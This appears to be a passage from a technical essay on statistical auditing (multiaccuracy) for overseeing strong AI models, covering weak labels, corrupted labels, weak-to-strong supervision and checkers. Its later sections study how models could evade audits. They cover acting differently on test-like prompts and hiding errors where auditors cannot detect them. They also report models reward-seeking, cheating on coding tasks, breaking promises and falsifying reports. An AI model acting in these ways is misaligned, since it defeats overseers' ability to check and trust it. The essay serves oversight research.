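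Suppose 30% of all cases are positive, and 40% of the known positives belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population. The average of c(x) · y is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the predictor outputs 0.5 throughout the group, the average of c(x) · f(x) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The correlation is −0.02, so predictions in the group are too low by 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.10 on average. But if someone wrongly believes that only 25% of all cases are positive, both averages are 0.10 and the audit misses the error.

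The method can work without labelled cases, given two batches with different known shares of positives. If the shares are 70% and 20%, and the group makes up 30% of the first batch and 20% of the second, then solving two equations shows that the group contains 36% of all positives and 16% of all negatives. This assumes that positives have the same distribution in both batches, and that negatives do too.

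Futami and Ishida created weak labels of these kinds from fully labelled datasets. On tabular data, their estimates of the multicalibration error mostly agreed with estimates from the true labels. Corrections based on weak labels also improved many models, including image and text classifiers. The estimates were less reliable in a third setting, where the data are positive cases, each with a probability attached. This was probably because another model had to estimate those probabilities.

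For oversight, the two-batch version looks more promising, because people sometimes learn how many of a system's decisions turned out badly without learning which ones. Lists of confirmed failures are riskier to use, because the method needs a random sample of all failures and people confirm only the ones they can recognise.

In other cases the labels are complete but group membership is missing, for instance because a hospital may not record race. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, use a second model to guess who belongs to each group. If the guess is wrong for a share e of the population and the predictor's squared loss is L, then

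true violation ≤ violation on the guessed group + the smaller of e and √(L · e).

The term e appears because the true and guessed groups differ for only a share e of people, each with a residual of at most 1. With e = 0.04 and L = 0.01, the second expression gives the tighter bound, 0.02.

Bharti and colleagues corrected decision trees on the guessed groups and recalculated the guaranteed limit on the worst multicalibration error. This limit fell from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for public health insurance, and from 0.42 to 0.13 for a lung condition in chest X-rays. On the income task, the guess of who was a white woman was wrong for 12.2% of people, which probably accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.13. Measuring e also requires data that record the groups.

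This method needs the true label of every case, so it doesn't help an overseer who lacks them. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the correlation between the predictor's error and any test shifts by at most e, but the mean error in a small group can still shift a lot.

### Corrupted labels in one part of the data

In ordinary training, bad labels from a single source, such as one unreliable website or one group of survey respondents, can affect predictions for everyone. *Multigroup Robustness* gives the extreme example of an algorithm that must predict the more common label, 0 or 1, for everybody. If the labels are split almost evenly, changing a handful of them reverses the prediction for the whole population.

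Multiaccuracy prevents this kind of spillover. In each tested group, a multiaccurate predictor's average prediction matches the average label to within the tolerance. If the corruption doesn't affect a group's data, the group's average label stays the same, so its average prediction hardly changes. *Multigroup Robustness* proves this even for an adversary who can add, delete and relabel examples at will outside the group. It also proves, conversely, that any algorithm with this protection must be multiaccurate if it is accurate on average over the population when the data are clean.

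In experiments with US census data, changing white men's labels from 0 to 1 biased the predictions of a logistic regression and a small neural network for other groups too. Running the auditing loop on the same corrupted data kept the errors for those groups small without lowering accuracy. The audit still reproduces the labels' bias within the corrupted group. An overseer benefits if the unreliable labels are confined to certain topics and the auditor can test the other topics separately. If the labellers lack the expertise to label any topic reliably, there is no group with clean labels for the audit to protect.

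*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) connects multiaccuracy to a different guarantee against corrupted labels. Suppose the true labels follow some yes-or-no rule in the auditor class and an adversary changes 10% of them. If we use a multiaccurate predictor's output as the probability of answering yes, the error rate is at most 10% plus the tolerance. But if a simple rule in the auditor class already gives the right answers, we hardly need a stronger model.

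### Weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision starts from the same kind of labels. It trains a strong model, called the student, on the labels of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the student will become more accurate than the supervisor. This depends on the student not copying the errors in the labels, whereas each correction in an audit brings the predictor closer to the labels.

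Li and Cai calculate how much of its supervisor's error a student copies in a simple case, where the student fits a linear function of fixed features to unlimited data. The student's squared error is the squared error it would have had with true labels, plus the squared size of the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. An audit filters label bias similarly, because only bias that correlates with some test affects the result. A small auditor therefore copies fewer of the labellers' mistakes than a large one, though it also finds fewer of the predictor's. A strong student has richer features, so it may be able to learn its supervisor's mistakes quite accurately.

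Unlabelled data cannot show whether training on a supervisor's labels will lower or raise the error. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical, and only the true labels differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one world and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. Without true labels, no procedure can identify the correct world more than half the time in both worlds.

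Errors linked to groups are a particular problem. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors trained on unbalanced data, such as photographs in which 95% of the birds appear against their usual background. In their theory, a student with enough data always beats its supervisor if the minority group, here the birds against an unusual background, makes up the same share of both models' data. As the shares diverge, the advantage shrinks and can disappear. On four image datasets, training the student on more balanced data than its supervisor reduced the gain. Presumably the supervisor mislabels many of the unusual cases, so a student trained on more of them has more wrong labels to copy.

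Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, which raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons without using any information about the groups. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise tries to learn which of the supervisor's labels to trust. Stopping training early may also help. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small neural network trained on plenty of weakly labelled data and found that it corrected wrong labels early on, but that training for too long could make it worse again. To know when to stop, a developer needs a way to measure the true error.

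A few true labels would help both approaches, but how much they help depends on the question. Li and Cai show that choosing how to weight five supervisors requires estimating at most four unknown quantities, however complex the student's features are. Measuring the strong model itself takes more true labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered evaluations that combine many labels from a judge model with a few true ones. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its labels can at most halve the number of true labels needed. If the same limit applied to the 1% group above, the overseer would still need 5,000 true labels.

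## Whether the audit holds against a model that adapts to it

Even with plenty of correct labels, an audit applies only to the function the auditor examined. Kim and colleagues allow an adversary to design that function, but the adversary must choose it before the audit set is drawn. Their guarantee also bounds only errors that correlate with a test in the auditor class. Cryptographic results show that a model can have faults that no efficient black-box test can detect.

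How much protection remains depends on whether the model stays fixed, changes after the audit, or learns from the audit's verdict.

### A fixed model

A fixed model doesn't change in response to an audit, but its designer may have anticipated one. A designer who knows the auditor will use shallow trees on 20 features can place errors where such trees can't separate them, as in the earlier examples of useless predictors that pass the audit. The guarantee still holds for every group that the trees can pick out.

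A fixed function can also behave differently in the audit and in use if the inputs differ. Suppose a language model's confidence scores are accurate on prompts that look like test questions and 0.3 too high on all others. If every prompt in the audit set looks like a test question, the audit's averages don't include any of the others, and the model passes even with a tolerance of zero.

The overseer can avoid this problem by recording the model's outputs in ordinary use and later choosing at random which ones to label, since the audit needs only inputs, predictions and labels. If 95% of the recorded prompts don't look like tests, the average residual is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, which even the simplest test detects. But the model has already acted on those prompts by the time anyone checks its outputs.

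### A model that changes after the audit

Companies keep updating their models, and a thorough audit can take months. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies what an auditor can still certify, focusing on statistical parity, which compares the shares of two groups that receive a positive prediction. An earlier approach required the owner to keep all predictions on the audit points unchanged, which practically ruled out any real update. Ajarra and Basu instead have the owner announce the class of models the replacement will come from, such as random forests. The auditor estimates the current model's disparity from a sample of its predictions, then looks for models in the new class with the same disparity.

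They prove that an auditor can find at least one such model from a limited sample if and only if the SP dimension is finite. This dimension measures how many different ways the class can treat the two groups, and is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. In experiments on criminal justice and school records, they replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. They report that the error in the disparity stayed below 0.005, but their summary of the results with 1,000 samples lists errors of 0.023 and 0.008.

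Parity depends only on predictions, so these results don't carry over directly to multiaccuracy, which also involves the true labels. But a short calculation shows how much of an old multiaccuracy audit survives an update. If f is the audited model and f′ the new one, then for every test c,

E[c(x) · (f′(x) − y)] = E[c(x) · (f(x) − y)] + E[c(x) · (f′(x) − f(x))].

The audit has already bounded the first term on the right by α. The second term contains no labels, so the overseer can estimate it by running both models on unlabelled inputs. If the update changes predictions by 0.005 on average, a model that passed with a tolerance of 0.01 before the update will pass with a tolerance of 0.015 after it.

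A large update to the predictor requires a new audit, and the old corrections can make the updated predictions less accurate. In the earlier example, the predictor output 0.5 for everyone, and the correction raised this to 0.7 for the first half of the population. If the developer retrains the predictor and it now correctly outputs 0.7 for that half, the old correction raises it to 0.9.

If a model changes constantly, an overseer could correct each prediction as it comes. In online multicalibration, a forecaster repeatedly sees an input, makes a prediction and then learns the true label. There is no fixed population, and an adversary may choose the next input and label. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), the adversary may even know the probability of each prediction the forecaster could make next, but not which one it will make. The strong model's current score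 can be part of the input, so the corrected predictions should keep their guarantee even if the model changes after every label.

The guarantee covers the total error over T cases. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this total must grow as T^(2/3) in the worst case, even with only three groups, if group membership can depend on the forecaster's prediction. Known algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. For a million cases, the total is about 10,000, or 0.01 per case, ignoring constants. On easier sequences, the algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) can get closer to √T, which is 1,000 for a million cases.

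These are good rates, but a total of 10,000 allows predictions that are accurate for 990,000 cases and completely wrong for the last 10,000. The method also needs a true label after every prediction, which most overseers of a capable model can't expect to get.

### A model trained on the verdict

The most worrying case is a model whose training rewards it for passing the audit. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why such training could make oversight less reliable. The paper considers a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Training on human feedback therefore rewards work that looks correct to reviewers. It removes the mistakes they notice and leaves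 the ones they miss, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

For example, suppose an agent makes 100 obvious mistakes, each of which reviewers catch with probability 90%, and 100 subtle ones, each of which they catch with probability 10%. If training removes every mistake that reviewers catch, about 10 obvious and 90 subtle ones remain. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but a second review would catch only 18% of them, compared with 50% before.

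Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes move to where nobody looks, but they offer no experiment to show it. They mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Evaluators caught that behaviour, so it doesn't show this either.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides better evidence that training can make a model adapt to whatever scores it. The paper examines versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether the model follows the developers or the grader.

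To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

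The early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when the documents said that the grader rewards completion, and in 24% when they said that it rewards honesty. The late version did so in 87% and 9% of runs, so it was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The results were similar for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law, but their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The method also gave plausible results for models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b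 and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

This is fairly strong evidence about one training run, but the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main evaluations. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

### Whether the same thing happens to a statistical auditor

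A multiaccuracy auditor compares predictions with labels, so arguments can't persuade it as they could a human reviewer. If training lowers the correlation between the auditor's output and the predictor's errors on fresh, correctly labelled data, the predictor has improved on that test. The concern about flawed judgement applies only if the labels come from people with flawed judgement.

There is no particular reason why removing the errors an auditor can detect would create errors it can't, unless training also rewards something that conflicts with accuracy. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.6, and half of the applicants in some group would repay. Training rewards the model for passing the audit and for approving more applicants. If the model gave everyone in the group a score of 0.61, it would fail the audit because the average would be 0.11 too high. But it could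 give 0.61 to 80% of them and 0.06 to the other 20%, split by a pattern that the auditor can't detect. The average is then 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.5, so the model passes, and 80% of the group get a loan. A calibration check would expose this, since only half of those with a score of 0.61 repay.

If the auditor's findings only adjust the outputs, the model receives no reward for passing, so the process that probably produced the late o3 version's behaviour is absent. Models could still come to evade the audit in two indirect ways. A model that has learned to look for graders elsewhere in its training may recognise an audit and behave differently during it, which is another reason to label examples from ordinary use instead of special test prompts. The developer may also use the audit's results to choose between models. If a certain flaw escapes the audit 5% of the time, and a developer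 trains 20 versions that all have it, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent.

Selecting answers by an audited score creates similar pressure without any training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The user sees only the answer with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when N is large, the result depends almost entirely on the very highest scores.

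Suppose the scores are accurate except in the top 1% for each prompt, where they are too high by 0.5. The correlation with the test "top 1%" is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the scores pass an audit with a tolerance of 0.01. But the highest-scoring of 64 answers comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, so the answers users see are correct about 24 percentage points less often than their scores indicate.

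Whether selection backfires depends on how the errors in the scores are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on an answer's quality, a very high score nearly always indicates a good answer, and a larger N keeps helping. If the probability of an error falls only exponentially with its size, the benefit levels off, but the selected answer stays better than a random one. If it falls more slowly, a very high score usually comes from a huge error, and for very large N the selected answer is no better on average than a random one.

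Gui and colleagues found few such failures. On public data covering several subjects and reward models, all were in code generation. In a separate experiment with 500 mathematics problems, one reward model failed when it was given only the answers, without the questions. Its accuracy was highest with 4 answers to choose from and 6 points lower with 256. No reward model showed a significant decline when it was also given the question. Checking accuracy among the top-ranked answers on separate labelled data predicted fairly reliably where limiting the number of answers would help. An overseer who plans to select answers by score should therefore audit the highest-scoring ones separately.

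### Keeping the audit informative

The simplest precaution is to keep the audit's results out of training and out of the choice between versions. Højmark and colleagues give some indirect support for this, arguing that punishing a reward-seeking model's bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader checks in that setting. But they did not test whether withholding an audit's results prevents adaptation. Withholding them also has a drawback, because a developer who learns that a model fails on some group will naturally want to fix it. One could use some auditors to improve the model and reserve others, with different features and test functions, for a final check.

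Auditing on fresh data prevents a model from passing just because it was trained to fit the labels in the audit set. It doesn't help if training has moved the errors to where shallow trees can't detect them, since the same trees will miss them in new data too.

The remaining option is to expand the auditor class. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes opening the search to the public, much as software companies pay outsiders to find security flaws.

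1. Anyone may submit a group and a model that does better than the current one on that group. Both can be arbitrarily complicated.
2. A program measures the improvement on a holdout set, a labelled sample that participants never see. It accepts the submission if the group's share of the population times the reduction in its average loss is large enough.
3. If it accepts, the new model handles inputs from that group, and the current model handles the rest.

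Requiring a better model rules out complaints about groups that are just hard to predict. A large enough error that a multiaccuracy auditor finds still qualifies as a complaint, because shifting the old model's scores can produce the better model.

Each accepted submission lowers the overall loss, so the number of accepted submissions has a limit. If the organiser pays in proportion to the improvement, the total cost also has a limit. Later submissions could undo earlier improvements, but Globus-Harris and colleagues show how to prevent this, apart from small statistical errors.

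Participants can study earlier decisions before they submit again, which would normally let them overfit the holdout set. But they learn only whether each submission passed, and few can pass, so the decisions reveal very little about the holdout data. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. For improvements of at least 0.01 and a 5% chance of any wrong decision, the bound is about 690 million labels for a thousand submissions and 1.1 billion for a million. Adding noise to the measurements would reduce these numbers by a factor of about ten. Even so, the theorem is more useful for showing that repeated checking is possible than for planning a real bounty.

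An open auditor class is harder to train against because nobody knows in advance what participants will try. It still can't reveal errors on kinds of input missing from the data, or errors that depend on features nobody collected. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports that companies running their own programmes have a conflict of interest and few incentives to act on the findings.

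### Making the strong model prove its answers

Multiaccuracy auditing needs only the strong model's usual outputs, while other schemes require the model to help the checker. In debate, two strong models argue for different answers before a weak judge, and the guarantee assumes that one of them is truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption by using an overseer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later.

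One protocol verifies the result of a known procedure that combines many small judgements. For example, the procedure might combine thousands of judgements about individual records to decide whether a company broke a law. A human expert could make each of these judgements. The strong model first fixes a complete list of the judgements and a record of the calculation, encoded so that the checker can verify the calculation by reading only a few entries. Before each question, the checker restores the model to its state just after it fixed the list, so the model can't adapt its answer to the other questions. The checker then compares a random sample of the judgements with the expert's.

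A small sample of judgements is enough only if the procedure is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements never changes the result. If the result survives any change to 10% of them, it can be wrong only when more than 10% are wrong, and a sample of 18 then includes at least one wrong judgement with probability 85% or more. Repeating the whole protocol can make undetected cheating as unlikely as needed.

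Guan and colleagues tested this on a procedure that takes the majority vote of a small classifier's guesses, each based on six pixels of a handwritten digit. With 67 million guesses, the checker had to look up only about 80. It needed an eighth of the time that running the procedure would take, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. The prover needed about 60 times as long as running the procedure. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proof of concept, since anyone could estimate the majority by sampling the guesses without a prover.

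| | Multiaccuracy auditing | Rewindable proof |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's task | give its usual predictions | prove each result |
| Assumption about the model | stays the same after the audit | has no memory that survives a restore |
| Assumption about the task | errors correlate with a test the auditor can learn | a known procedure, robust to a few wrong judgements |
| Source of truth | labelled sample of inputs | correct answers to any small judgement on request |
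| Guarantee | small average errors for tested groups | each accepted result is very probably correct |

The proof holds against every possible strategy, so a model gains nothing from being trained against the checker, provided it can't store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. This protects against adaptation much better than any audit does. But the proof establishes only that a result follows from a procedure and its judgements. It can't show that a borrower will repay a loan, whereas an audit can compare predictions of repayment with what happened.

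If people make the small judgements, their errors also remain a weak point. Bowkis and colleagues point out that dividing a hard question into parts helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. If experts consistently misread a certain kind of record, an honest prover will reproduce their mistake and the checker will accept the result.
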